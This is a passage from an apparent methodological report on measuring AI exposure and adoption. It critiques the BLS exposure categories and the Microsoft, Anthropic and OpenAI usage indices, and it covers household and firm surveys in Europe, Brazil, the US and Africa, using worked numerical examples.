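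Uniform scores probably overstate exposure in low-income countries, which is why Demombynes and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound. Estimating by how much requires recent surveys of the tasks workers in those countries do.

### The American exposure categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, which place occupations in four groups: low, moderate, high and very high. The very high group contains 206 occupations. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the bureau combined five outside sources, three estimating what AI could do and two recording what people used Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for.

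Combining several sources makes the result less dependent on any one research team's judgement. But the categories mix exposure with use, so a researcher who used them to test whether exposed workers use AI more would partly be comparing use with itself. The categories also rank occupations relative to one another, so they are unsuitable for tracking exposure over time. If AI became twice as good at every job, no occupation would change category. Another country could use the categories, but they reflect American job descriptions and how people use two products.

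The bureau published the categories alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035, and the two often diverge. In the top group, for example, the bureau expects employment to fall by 5% for customer service representatives and to grow by nearly 4% for web developers. It also projects a drop of nearly 28% for telephone operators, which it links to automated phone systems rather than to AI alone.

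### Choosing groups with the scores

*BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections* describes how forecasters at the Bureau of Labor Statistics used two published sets of scores to pick out occupations, then researched those occupations in detail. A statistical office can do the same when it designs a survey.

Suppose female clerks make up 5% of workers in the example country. A random sample of 1,000 workers would include about 50 of them. Suppose the last census also shows that they make up 13% of workers in a group of districts that together hold a fifth of the workforce, and 3% elsewhere. If the office held half of its 1,000 interviews in those districts, it would expect to reach 500 × 0.13 + 500 × 0.03 = 80 female clerks. Statisticians would give each interview in those districts less weight so that the extra interviews don't distort the national figures.

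The office still needs to interview people in less exposed jobs to have a comparison group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used exposure to make this kind of comparison in American payroll data. The example claim used shop workers as the comparison group, but the ILO–NASK index places many sales jobs among those AI could augment, so AI could affect both groups, though their degree of exposure differs. Farmers have lower scores but make a worse comparison in most other ways, since a drought can halve their earnings without affecting office workers. It is sensible to choose several comparison groups before seeing the results and to check that the choice holds up under more than one index.

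Exposure scores will change as AI improves. Analysts can attach new scores to old data if the survey recorded each person's occupation in enough detail. The broad groups in published tables are often too coarse for this, and one combines lawyers with musicians. Murugan and colleagues had to leave out 26 countries that had some employment data: nine published only the broadest occupational groups, nine used only the previous international classification, six had low-reliability data, and two gave no usable breakdown. Recording detailed occupations in the next labour force survey would improve a country's baseline more than commissioning its own exposure index.

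### Why exposure is not a forecast of job losses

Even a perfect exposure score would leave out how much more work people want done when it becomes cheaper. Suppose ten clerks each process 100 letters a week, and an AI tool lets each of them process 125. If clients still send 1,000 letters, the employer needs eight clerks. If faster service brings in 1,250 letters, the employer needs ten clerks, and at 1,500 it needs twelve. The clerks' exposure score is the same in all three cases. The score also omits wages, the price of the software, labour law and managers' choices, which all affect the outcome.

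In a Pew Research Center analysis from 2026, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women*, Smith reports that American men's employment grew faster than women's in the occupations most exposed to AI. Workers without a bachelor's degree account for much of the gap. Exposure scores alone wouldn't have predicted the gap, because men and women in the same job have the same score. The figures don't show that AI caused it.

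Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research but cannot yet tell policymakers* accepts that exposure scores can help governments target support while better data are missing. Using scores this way is riskier than using them to design a survey, because a government that retrains the wrong people spends its budget on workers who didn't need help, while a statistical office that oversamples the wrong group loses some precision.

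Indirect losses, like those of the street vendor whose customers lose their office jobs, can also cross borders. Tajikistan's mix of jobs gives it a below-average exposure of 0.22, but remittances, mostly from Russia, were worth almost half of its GDP in 2024. When Murugan and colleagues accounted for exposure in the countries the remittances come from, Tajikistan's figure rose to 0.30. But their calculation uses the average exposure of all workers in Russia, and Tajik migrants there may do quite different work, such as construction. A household survey could settle this by asking families who receive remittances what job the sender does.

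## Reading the AI-usage indices that companies publish

Exposure scores describe what AI could do, but a statistical office also needs to know who uses it. Few low-income countries have surveyed their residents about AI use, so the figures that governments and journalists quote for them come mostly from three American companies. Microsoft estimates the share of people who use AI tools. Anthropic compares each country's use of its chatbot, Claude, with the country's population. OpenAI ranks countries by their use of ChatGPT. All three measures start from usage telemetry, and none directly counts AI users.

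### Microsoft's AI User Share

AI User Share is Microsoft's estimate of the share of a country's working-age population, meaning people aged 15 to 64, that uses AI tools. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, give the basic formula:

AI User Share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a desktop device × mobile scaling factor

The first term comes mainly from logs of visits to AI sites on Windows computers whose users let Microsoft collect diagnostic data. Murugan and colleagues include 19 tools, among them ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Microsoft's own Copilot. An assistant inside a phone's messaging app would not appear in these logs.

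Microsoft leaves out anyone who used its software for less than 90 minutes in the month, or about three minutes a day, whether or not they used AI. It does this to remove people who do most of their browsing on another device and would pull the AI figure down. Suppose 150 of 600 regular Windows users visit AI sites, along with 10 of 400 occasional users. The AI share is 16% with everyone included and 25% without the occasional users. The formula then applies the 25% to everyone with a computer, including occasional users. This probably matters more where many people have only occasional access to a computer.

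In some countries, particularly in parts of Europe, most users refuse to share data. If a country's opt-in rate is below the world average, Microsoft blends its AI share with the world's:

blended share = w × country's own share + (1 − w) × world average

Here w is the country's opt-in rate divided by the average opt-in rate. If 15% of users opt in, compared with 60% worldwide, w is 0.25. If 40% of the country's observed users use AI and the world average is 16%, the country's blended share is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 16 = 22%. Blending stops a small, odd sample from producing an extreme estimate, but it makes change harder to track. If the world average rises from 16% to 20% and nothing changes in this country, its blended share still rises from 22% to 25%.

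### From computers to people

To estimate how many people have a computer, Microsoft counts active Windows devices and divides by Windows' share of the PC and tablet market, which it gets from the web-traffic firm StatCounter. Dividing the result by the working-age population gives devices per adult. Microsoft doesn't use this ratio directly. It rescales it:

device factor = 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio) + 0.1

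A country at the 90th percentile gets a factor of 1, and the country with the fewest computers gets 0.1. Misra and colleagues added the 0.1 because countries with few devices could otherwise receive unrealistically low estimates.

In the last step, Microsoft accounts for phones by multiplying the desktop share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, again from StatCounter, to get a mobile share. It then adds the two shares and subtracts their product, which is the expected overlap if using AI on a computer and using it on a phone were unrelated.

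Suppose that in the example country with the clerks, 20% of Microsoft users use AI, there are 0.05 devices per adult, and the mobile factor is 3. The lowest device ratio in the world is 0.01 and the 90th percentile is 0.9. The right-hand column repeats the calculation with the raw device ratio instead of the rescaled one.

| Step | Microsoft's formula | Raw device ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft users who use AI | 20% | 20% |
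| Device factor | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Adults using AI on a computer | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| Adults using AI on a phone | 8.4% | 3.0% |
| Overlap | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| AI User Share | 11.0% | 4.0% |

Most of the 11% comes from the added constant of 0.1. Without it, the formula would give 3.2%. Even the country with the fewest computers would get 7.9% if it had the same AI share and mobile factor.

The 4% isn't necessarily right either, because the raw ratio ignores that several people may share one computer. But there is reason to doubt the 11%: if 32% of the country's adults are online, it would mean that about 34% of internet users use AI, although only 20% of the country's computer users do. At 4%, the figure would be 12%. Misra and colleagues divide AI User Share by internet access in this way and find substantial latent demand for AI among connected people in poorer countries. In the example, much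 of that demand would come from the constant.

The phone estimate is also uncertain. It assumes that the mobile-to-desktop ratio for AI matches the ratio for the web in general, and that traffic reflects the number of users. The total also depends on how many people use AI on both devices. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the total in the example would be 8.4% instead of 11.0%. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the true overlap is probably larger than their method assumes, so the final figure may be slightly too high.

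Another rule can cause sudden jumps in the AI User Share. If a country's mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times the regional average, Microsoft replaces it with that average. Suppose the average is 3 and the other numbers are the same as in the example. A country with a ratio of 5.3 keeps it and has an AI User Share of about 17%. A country with a ratio of 5.5 is assigned a ratio of 3 and has a share of 11%, even though its people rely on phones more.

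Misra and colleagues accept that the mobile assumptions are hard to validate, but point out that scaling for phones does not change the underlying desktop trends. This is a fair defence of the index as a measure of growth. If AI use among Microsoft users in the example rose from 20% to 24% and the other inputs stayed the same, the estimate would grow by about 20% with either device factor. However, Microsoft's version would rise by 2.1 percentage points and the raw version by 0.8. The index is therefore a better measure of how fast AI use is growing within a country than of how many people use it there.

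### Pooled countries and later editions

Microsoft reports individual figures only for countries with enough traffic and at least 2 million people. It groups many of the others by region. Its East Africa group consists of Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda. Ethiopia has more than 100 million people, so it is presumably in the group because it had too little traffic.

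A single figure for these eight countries is a poor guide to any one of them, because their job mixes differ widely. Burundi has the lowest exposure score in Murugan and colleagues' study, while Somalia's is slightly above Egypt's. If use doubled in Uganda and stalled in Ethiopia, the pooled figure would show a change somewhere in between. A researcher who assigned that figure to all eight countries would also have only one observation, repeated eight times.

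The method seems to have stayed the same since 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) refers readers to the original technical paper and describes the measure as a continuation. It also reports that South Korea's AI User Share has grown by 43.2% since the first half of 2025, reaching 37.1%. This implies a starting share of 25.9%, which matches the technical paper.

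The Q1 edition lists internet penetration among its adjustments, but the formula in the technical paper has no separate term for it. This may be a loose description of the device and mobile steps, or an extra step. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the next edition, for the second quarter of 2026, came out on 21 September and covers 147 economies. A Turkish account of that edition, *Yapay zekâ kullanımı yüzde 18,8'e çıktı* (Küstür, 2026), lists the same adjustments, including internet access. Even if the method stays the same, new device counts or traffic ratios can change a country's figure without any change in AI use.

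The index has two larger drawbacks as a disaggregated baseline. The earliest data in the technical paper are from late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and the published figures are national or regional, with no breakdown by age or gender. The age range of 15 to 64 applies only to the population total that Microsoft divides by, because the logs don't screen users by age.

### The Anthropic AI Usage Index

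Anthropic publishes data on how people use Claude in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. The reports include a measure for countries and regions, the Anthropic AI Usage Index:

AI Usage Index = place's share of Claude use ÷ place's share of the working-age population

A value of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as expected for its population. In Anthropic's September 2025 report, Israel had the highest value at 7.0, followed by Singapore at about 4.6, while Indonesia had 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. These values are more than a year old, and the index can change quickly because each country's value depends on use in all other countries.

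For the same reason, a country's index can fall while its use of Claude rises. Suppose a country has 1% of the world's working-age population and accounts for 500,000 of 100 million Claude conversations. Its share of use is 0.5%, so its index is 0.5. A year later its conversations have grown by 80% to 900,000, but the world total has doubled to 200 million. Its share is now 0.45%, so its index has fallen by 10% to 0.45.

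The index also can't show whether worldwide use of Claude is growing. The countries' index values, weighted by population share, always add up to 1, so a rise in one country requires a fall somewhere else. To measure growth, an analyst needs the number of conversations, or at least the world total to multiply by each country's share of use.

Claude is also only one of many AI products, so Nigeria's index would fall if people there switched from Claude to ChatGPT, even if more Nigerians took up AI. Because the index measures the amount of use, one programmer who has 200 conversations a month counts as much as 200 people who have one each. The index is therefore a poor guide to how many people in a country use AI, and a worse guide to who they are.

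The data can also cover only a short period. Murugan and colleagues used Anthropic's country figures for 5 to 12 February 2026. A school holiday or an internet shutdown that week could have changed a country's result.

Murugan and colleagues cite Anthropic's interviews with 81,000 Claude users, in which people whose occupations had more observed exposure were more likely to worry about losing their jobs to AI. The sample is large but includes only Claude users, so it leaves out, for example, a translator who loses clients to a chatbot without ever using one. The finding is also about worry, which may be higher in exposed jobs because people in them read more about AI.

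### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI Signals, launched in February 2026, ranks countries by ChatGPT messages per person. It uses a sample of messages from consumer accounts and publishes the ranks without the underlying rates. The data exclude some countries and the plans that companies buy for their staff.

The missing business plans matter for studies of work. If a bank's clerks draft letters with their personal ChatGPT accounts and the bank then buys everyone a business plan, those work messages disappear from the data, even if the clerks use ChatGPT more than before. A country could therefore drop in the ranking as more of its employers adopt AI.

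Ranks also don't show how far apart countries are. Suppose adults in countries A, B and C send an average of 100, 99 and 10 messages a year, and the next year the averages are 100, 101 and 60. C's use has grown sixfold but it still ranks third, while A has dropped from first to second without any change in its use. This is a serious limitation for a baseline, because the change in a country's rank doesn't measure the growth in its use.

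Unlike the other two, Signals includes information on age and gender, though both have weaknesses. Age is based on what users enter when they register, so a 15-year-old who gives a false birth year counts as an adult. OpenAI infers gender from first names, which fails for unisex names, nicknames and names missing from the reference lists.

The unclassified names can matter a lot. Suppose 30% of a country's messages come from accounts whose names OpenAI can't classify, and 55% of the remaining messages come from people with feminine names. Women's true share of all messages could then be anywhere from 38.5% (0.55 × 70%), if men sent all the unclassified messages, to 68.5%, if women sent all of them. The data alone can't narrow this range, so we can't tell from them whether women sent most of the messages. They did only if they sent more than about 38% of the unclassified ones.

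That may well be the case, and assuming that unclassified accounts resemble the others gives 55%. But this assumption is weakest where the name lists are incomplete, which is more likely for languages with little data. If 60% of messages were unclassified, the range would run from 22% to 82%. The bounds also assume that the classifications are all correct, so misclassified names, or a family sharing the father's account, would widen them.

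Changes over time have the same problem. If the feminine share of classified messages rose from 52% to 55%, the true share could still have fallen, because the mix of people behind the unclassified names might have changed. The share of messages women send can also differ from their share of users. If 40 women send 10 messages each and 60 men send 5 each, women send 57% of the messages but make up 40% of the users.

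### Comparing the three indices

In a July 2026 paper, Murugan and colleagues matched all three companies' data to their exposure scores. The table summarises the indices and gives the number of countries they could match.

| | Microsoft | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Visits to 19 AI tools, mainly from Windows computers | Use of Claude | Sample of messages from consumer ChatGPT accounts |
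| Published measure | Estimated share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI | Share of use relative to share of population | Rank by messages per person |
| Can it show growth in use worldwide? | Yes | No | No |
| Age and gender | Neither | Neither | Self-reported age; gender from first names |
| Countries matched | 106 | 114 | 88 |
| Variation between countries that exposure explains | 61% | 77% | 81% |

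The match counts limit what anyone can learn from comparing the sources. With OpenAI's data, 53 of the 141 countries in the exposure study are missing. The counts don't fairly measure each index's coverage, though, because a country also needed detailed employment data to be matched. China, Canada and Saudi Arabia dropped out because they lacked it.

All three indices show more AI use in countries with more exposed jobs. The most exposed fifth of countries ranks on average at about the 87th percentile of OpenAI's ranking, and the least exposed fifth at about the 15th. The size of the difference depends heavily on the index. An increase of 0.10 in national exposure, roughly the difference between India and the United States, is associated with 12 times as much Claude use per working-age person. On Microsoft's measure, the same increase is associated with a rise of about 20 percentage points,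 which would nearly triple a starting level of 11%.

Part of this contrast is real, because Claude is a single product that may appeal most to people in office jobs, and heavy users raise its totals. But Microsoft's added constant raises the estimates for countries with few computers, which makes poor countries look more like rich ones.

The shared pattern is weak evidence that the indices are accurate. National income alone explains 84% of the variation in Claude use, more than exposure does. Once Murugan and colleagues account for income and the share of white-collar workers, exposure explains almost no additional variation in any of the three indices. An index with large errors for individual countries could still show the shared pattern if it broadly ranked rich countries above poor ones.

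Murugan and colleagues compare each index with exposure but not with the other two, so the indices could still differ considerably from one another. Exposure explains 61% of the variation in Microsoft's measure and 77% in Anthropic's (on a logarithmic scale). If both figures applied to the same set of countries, the correlation between the two measures could mathematically be as low as 0.39. It is probably higher, because both tend to rise with income, but checking requires the country-level data.

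A country's rank can vary widely between indices. Israel led Anthropic's index in September 2025, but Misra and colleagues ranked it 12th that year, with 34% of working-age people using AI. The United Arab Emirates led their ranking with 59%. Either country could truthfully call itself a world leader by citing the index it topped, but would have to explain its lower rank in the other.

Shifts between products can also make the indices diverge over time. Misra and colleagues found sharp increases in AI use after the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its assistant in January 2025. Their measure includes DeepSeek. An index of Claude or ChatGPT use would have missed these new users and shown a fall wherever people switched.

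### Is the gap between North and South widening?

Microsoft divides the world into the Global North (broadly, richer countries) and the Global South (broadly, poorer ones), and has reported a widening gap between them in each edition since the second half of 2025. The figures for that half-year come from Microsoft (2026), and those for the second quarter of 2026 come from Küstür. The last two columns compare North and South in two ways.

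| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has grown every time in percentage points but has barely changed as a ratio. The ratio rose slightly between early 2025 and early 2026, and its dip in the latest quarter is small enough to come from rounding. Reports that the gap is widening are therefore correct about points, but it would be wrong to conclude that the South is falling behind in proportion to where it started.

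The choice also changes the growth rates. In its Q1 2026 edition, Microsoft wrote that adoption in the North was growing more than twice as fast as in the South, based on gains of 2.8 and 1.3 percentage points. Relative to starting levels, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South. In the following quarter, the North gained 1.3 points and the South 0.8, or about 5% growth in both.

One would expect a gap in percentage points to grow early in the spread of any technology. If use doubles from 10% to 20% in one region and from 5% to 10% in another, the gap doubles from 5 to 10 points even though both grew at the same rate. Points still matter because they correspond to numbers of people, so a government planning how many people to train would look at them. A researcher asking whether AI spreads more slowly in poor countries would look at growth rates.

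Much of the gap reflects differences in internet access. The Q1 edition puts internet use at 90.1% of people in the North and 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI use by these figures implies that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.79. The calculation is rough because the internet figures cover people of all ages and are from 2024. It suggests that the gap would shrink by nearly half if the South had the North's internet access and the same share of Southern internet users used AI as today.

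The two regional averages also hide wide differences between countries. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, AI use grew by 20% in the North and 18% in the South. It grew by 36% in Thailand, 31% in Laos and 25% in Cambodia, so it must have grown much more slowly in some other countries in the South. The countries in the East Africa group can't be told apart.

The growth figures for Iran and Russia also need caution. Microsoft lists them among the 15 fastest-growing economies, with gains of 31% and 25%, but Misra and colleagues had warned that telemetry from both countries is limited and estimates may be incomplete. They gave a similar warning about China, which has close to a fifth of the world's working-age people and so could noticeably shift any regional average that includes it.

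Microsoft's method probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because the added constant raises the estimates for countries with few computers. Not counting phone use could make the gap look larger than it is, if many people in the South reach AI only through messaging apps. Neither problem is likely to reverse the ranking of North and South, but they make the size of the gap uncertain by more than the 2.8 points it reportedly grew.

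Second-hand figures need checking as well. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest edition, gives the same figures for North and South as Küstür. But it puts the United Arab Emirates at 70.1%, the previous quarter's value, while Küstür gives 73.3%.

### Will unequal use deepen inequality?

Anthropic's September 2025 report said that the benefits of AI may concentrate in regions that are already rich if productivity gains are larger in economies that use it more. In January 2026, press coverage of the Anthropic Economic Index dropped this condition and forecast that unequal use of AI would deepen inequality between countries.

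There are good reasons to take the forecast seriously. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and GDP per person. If AI makes its users more productive, and most of them live in rich countries, those countries will pull further ahead. Early users may also learn skills and reorganise their work in ways that latecomers find hard to copy.

But the usage data don't include incomes, and unequal use can accompany either rising or falling income inequality. Suppose average income is 50,000 in a rich country and 2,000 in a poor one, a ratio of 25. AI users make up 30% of people in the rich country and 15% in the poor one, and they initially earn their country's average income. If AI raises every user's income by 2%, average income rises by 0.6% in the rich country and 0.3% in the poor one, and the ratio grows to 25.07. If usage rates are the same but users in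 the poor country gain 5% while those in the rich country still gain 2%, perhaps because users in the poor country had less access to expert help before, average income in the poor country rises by 0.75% and the ratio falls to 24.96.

The example covers only gains to users. AI could also reduce the earnings of clerks and translators in rich countries, where more people hold exposed jobs. That would narrow the gap between countries but widen the gap within rich ones. Or companies in rich countries could use AI to replace workers abroad who have never used it, as may have happened on the online labour marketplace in the ILO and World Bank study. This would hurt poor countries, and no index of their own AI use could detect it.

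Rich countries use more AI, but this may be because people there have more computers and office jobs. The correlation between income and AI use could exist even if AI had no effect on income. The company series start in 2024 or later, so they can't show whether countries that adopted AI early began to grow faster than they had before.

What people use AI for may matter as much as how often they use it. Küstür reports that education and learning make up a larger share of requests to Microsoft's consumer Copilot in the Global South, but cautions against assuming the same for other AI services. If students account for much of the use in poor countries, gains in income might take years to appear, and comparing this year's usage with this year's wages would miss them.

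A proper test would compare incomes before and after AI spread, in countries and occupations that adopted it at different rates. It would also have to specify which kind of inequality it measures. A young clerk in the capital who starts using ChatGPT might raise her country's average income while widening the gap between her and a farmer without a phone.

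## Asking people and firms about their use of AI

Interviewers can ask people whether they use AI and record their age, gender, region and job, which makes it possible to compare groups that company data can't separate, such as young clerks and farmers. The results depend on how the question is worded and whom the interviewers can reach. In 2025, two surveys by the same Brazilian institute found that 32% and 58% of internet users had used generative AI.

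### What counts as using AI

Broad questions such as "Have you used AI?" often fail because people aren't sure what counts as AI, according to ITU's *Report of the EGH subgroup on measuring artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The Conversation's *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025) describes interviews with more than 3,000 people, of whom 37% had never heard of AI and another 36% knew very little about it. Some of them may use an AI assistant in a messaging app and still answer no. Goldschlag warns of a similar undercount at work, where people may not know that their specialised software contains AI.

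The ITU's experts therefore advise statistical offices to ask about something concrete, either an activity, such as generating an image, or an area of life, such as education. People recognise activities more easily, but new ones keep appearing, so the list soon needs changing. Areas of life stay the same from year to year, but someone who wrote a job application with a chatbot may not think of it unless the interviewer gives an example.

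Most offices also name products in their questions, and the products they choose affect the result. In 2025 Cetic.br, a Brazilian research centre that measures internet use, asked members of an online panel which tools they had used. In the resulting table, *Usuários de Internet que usaram ferramenta de IA generativa, por ferramenta utilizada*, 47% of internet users aged 16 and over had used ChatGPT, 42% Meta AI in WhatsApp and 30% Gemini. About 58% had used at least one tool, so a question about ChatGPT alone would have missed about 11% of internet users. The choice of products can also affect whether men or women appear to use AI more. Gemini had been used by 33% of men and 28% of women, and Meta AI by 40% of men and 45% of women.

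Someone who uses AI only to translate text would probably say yes to Austria's question, which names the translation service DeepL, but might say no to the EU-wide question, which names chatbots and image generators. Austria's 2025 list still included Google Bard, which Google had renamed Gemini the year before. Statistical offices need to update such lists, but every update can change the answers, so they should publish the exact wording with each result.

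The recall period has a similar effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 adults, 15 used AI last week, 6 last used it two months ago and 9 last used it eight months ago. A question about the past month, as in the United Kingdom, would put the share of users at 15%. A question about the past three months, as in Brazil, would put it at 21%, and one about the past year, as in Colombia, at 30%. Austria asks whether people have ever used AI. That share can hardly fall, so it can't show whether people tried AI and gave it up.

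Surveys that ask only about work would miss much of people's AI use. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 15.1% of people in the EU used generative AI for work and 25.1% for private purposes, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025). About a third used it for at least one purpose.

A yes-or-no question also doesn't measure how often people use AI. In Cetic.br's *Usuários de ferramenta de inteligência artificial, por frequência de uso*, 33% of the men who used AI did so every day or almost every day, compared with 25% of the women. The share was 24% among users aged 16 to 24 and 33% among those aged 45 to 59. Older Brazilians are less likely to use AI, but those who do seem to use it more regularly.

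The number of answers a survey allows also affects its results. Eurostat asks non-users for their main reason for not using AI tools, and 9% say they didn't know such tools existed. Cetic.br lets people give several reasons, and 52% of Brazilian non-users include this one. Brazilians may well be less aware of AI, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures.

### Who answers for whom

Many labour force surveys let one person answer for everyone in the household. This works well enough for employment, because a husband usually knows whether his wife has a job, but he is less likely to know whether she uses AI on her phone.

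Suppose 20% of women use AI. Half of all women answer the survey themselves, and husbands answer for the other half but know about only half of the AI users among them. The survey would record 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15%. If all men answered for themselves, this would add five points to the measured gender gap.

Cetic.br's main household survey interviews one selected resident about their own use, and its *Relatório de Coleta de Dados* describes up to four visits, on different days and at different times, to find that person at home. An office that can't afford return visits should at least record who answered, so that analysts can check whether women who answered for themselves reported more use than women whose husbands answered for them.

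### What surveys of individuals find

Eurostat runs the largest official survey. Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026) puts the survey's 2025 sample at around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74, who answered in person, by phone or online. Eurostat asked whether they had used generative AI tools in the last three months to create content such as text, images or code.

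According to Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026), 33% of people had used AI, with national figures ranging from 18% in Romania to 48% in Denmark. The gap between men and women was 5 percentage points, while the gap between people aged 16 to 24 and those aged 65 to 74 was 57. Use was 49% among people with a high level of education and 22% among those with little or none.

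Eurostat had no AI question for individuals before 2025, partly because its questionnaire takes so long to prepare. Officials started work on the 2023 survey in 2021 and had already published its legal acts when ChatGPT came out (Attwenger 2024, *Measuring how people use AI*). A country that can add a question within a few months can respond faster than the EU.

Cetic.br added three AI questions in 2025 and aligned them with Eurostat's. It interviewed 24,535 people aged 10 and over. The table compares the main results, including those from Cetic.br's online panel.

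| | Eurostat, 2025 | Brazil, face-to-face, 2025 | Brazil, online panel, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of | All people aged 16–74 | Internet users aged 10+ | Internet users aged 16+ |
| Total | 33% | 32% | 58% |
| Men | 35% | 35% | 56% |
| Women | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Aged 16–24 | 64% | 55% | 74% |
| Oldest group | 7% (65–74) | 6% (60+) | 40% (60+) |

Eurostat's percentages include people who are offline, while Brazil's cover only internet users, so the nearly identical EU and Brazilian figures in the first two columns are not directly comparable. Cetic.br's *TIC Domicílios 2025* (2025) reports that 85% of Brazilians aged 10 and over use the internet, so about 27% of all Brazilians of that age use generative AI. Internet use is 82% among men and 88% among women, which brings AI use to about 29% of all men and 26% of all women. The gender gap therefore shrinks by about half, from five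 points among internet users to between two and three points in the whole population.

The Brazilian survey also records AI use by informal workers, which payroll registers and company logs can't. Among internet users, 43% of formal workers and 33% of informal workers used generative AI. Of those who did, 65% of formal workers and 59% of informal workers used it for work. Multiplying these figures gives about 28% of online formal workers and 19% of online informal workers who use AI in their jobs. AI use among informal workers is therefore substantial in Brazil, but it may be lower in the countries where informal work is most common, which are much poorer and less connected.

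### Asking firms

Part of the claim about young clerks in the capital is that employers' use of AI is to blame, and a household survey can't establish that. The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI every two weeks since 2023, in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The sample is about 1.2 million businesses, according to a summary from the National Academies, and the bureau divides it into six panels. Each business answers once every 12 weeks for a year.

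The table sets the bureau's two wordings beside the one in Eurostat's separate survey of enterprises.

| Survey | What counts as using AI | Firms covered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, until October 2025 | AI in "producing goods or services" in the past two weeks | Employers of any size | About 10% in late 2025 |
| Census Bureau, since November 2025 | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Employers of any size | 17% at first |
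| Eurostat | Any of eight AI technologies, for any business purpose | At least 10 staff | 20% in 2025 |

European data show why the first wording gave such a low figure. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production, most commonly in marketing and sales. Applying that ratio to the 7% of American firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025 gives an estimate of 34% for any purpose, but the Census Bureau found only half that when it broadened its question.

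The St. Louis Fed's economists suggest that part of the remaining difference comes from the format. A manager who reads a list of eight technologies may recognise one that they wouldn't have thought of when asked a single general question. Two supplements to the American survey, which listed more technologies or more business functions, also produced higher rates. A conversion factor taken from one survey is therefore risky to apply to another.

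The bureau's change improved the measure but made it hard to compare results from before and after. According to Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, a Census economist opposed the change for this reason. The bureau could have kept the old wording for a random half of each panel during a few rounds. If, for example, 10% of firms given the old wording and 17% of those given the new wording had reported AI use in the same weeks, analysts could have attributed the seven-point difference to the wording and linked the two series with some confidence.

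More recent rounds found that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. In Europe, the share of firms with at least 10 employees that use AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat data in TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026).

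Workers report much more AI use than firms do. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the about 18% of American firms that used AI at the end of 2025 with the about 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI for work. Much of this gap disappears when larger firms get more weight. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18% of firms use AI, but those firms account for 32% of employment. The employment figure gives a bank with 1,000 staff more weight than a bakery with three. It isn't the share of workers who use AI, because it includes every employee of a firm even if only the marketing team uses it.

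The bureau also asks whether firms expect to use AI within six months, which can give early warning of a change. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to, close to the 21% that reported using it in the second quarter of 2026. The forecasts were less accurate in 2023. Firms' answers then implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%.

Business surveys have no breakdown by age or gender because the respondent is a firm. The American survey also excludes businesses without employees, and Eurostat's excludes those with fewer than ten. In a low-income country, these rules would leave out most enterprises. A survey of the larger employers in the capital could still help test the claim about clerks if it included specific questions about typing, data entry and customer correspondence.

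### Africa, Latin America and South Asia

*Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026), written for the World Bank, relied on web traffic and company data to compare AI use in rich and poor countries. It found that ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Like the Anthropic AI Usage Index, that ratio reflects the amount of use rather than the number of users.

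Research ICT Africa has included AI questions in its household survey for the first time. According to its *After Access surveys* (2026), interviewers in Kenya and Rwanda ask how often people use AI, what they use it for, how competent they feel and what they think it does to jobs. They also ask for the respondent's occupation, which the survey had not done before, so analysts will be able to compare AI use with exposure scores. The Kenyan interviews were complete by June 2026 and the Rwandan ones were under way, with public data due later in the year. Earlier rounds from Kenya (2022) and Rwanda (2018) can serve as baselines for phone ownership and internet use but not for AI.

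Afrobarometer, a network that runs opinion surveys across Africa, began a new round of face-to-face interviews and plans to cover up to 40 countries in 2026 and 2027. Its national samples of 1,200 to 2,400 adults would be large enough to give a rough national figure for AI use, but not figures for small subgroups.

In Latin America, Brazil and Colombia both have official questions about AI use. Colombia's statistical office includes AI tools in a list of things people did online in the past twelve months, and it names types of tool, such as design and writing, instead of products. This makes its results hard to compare with Brazil's.

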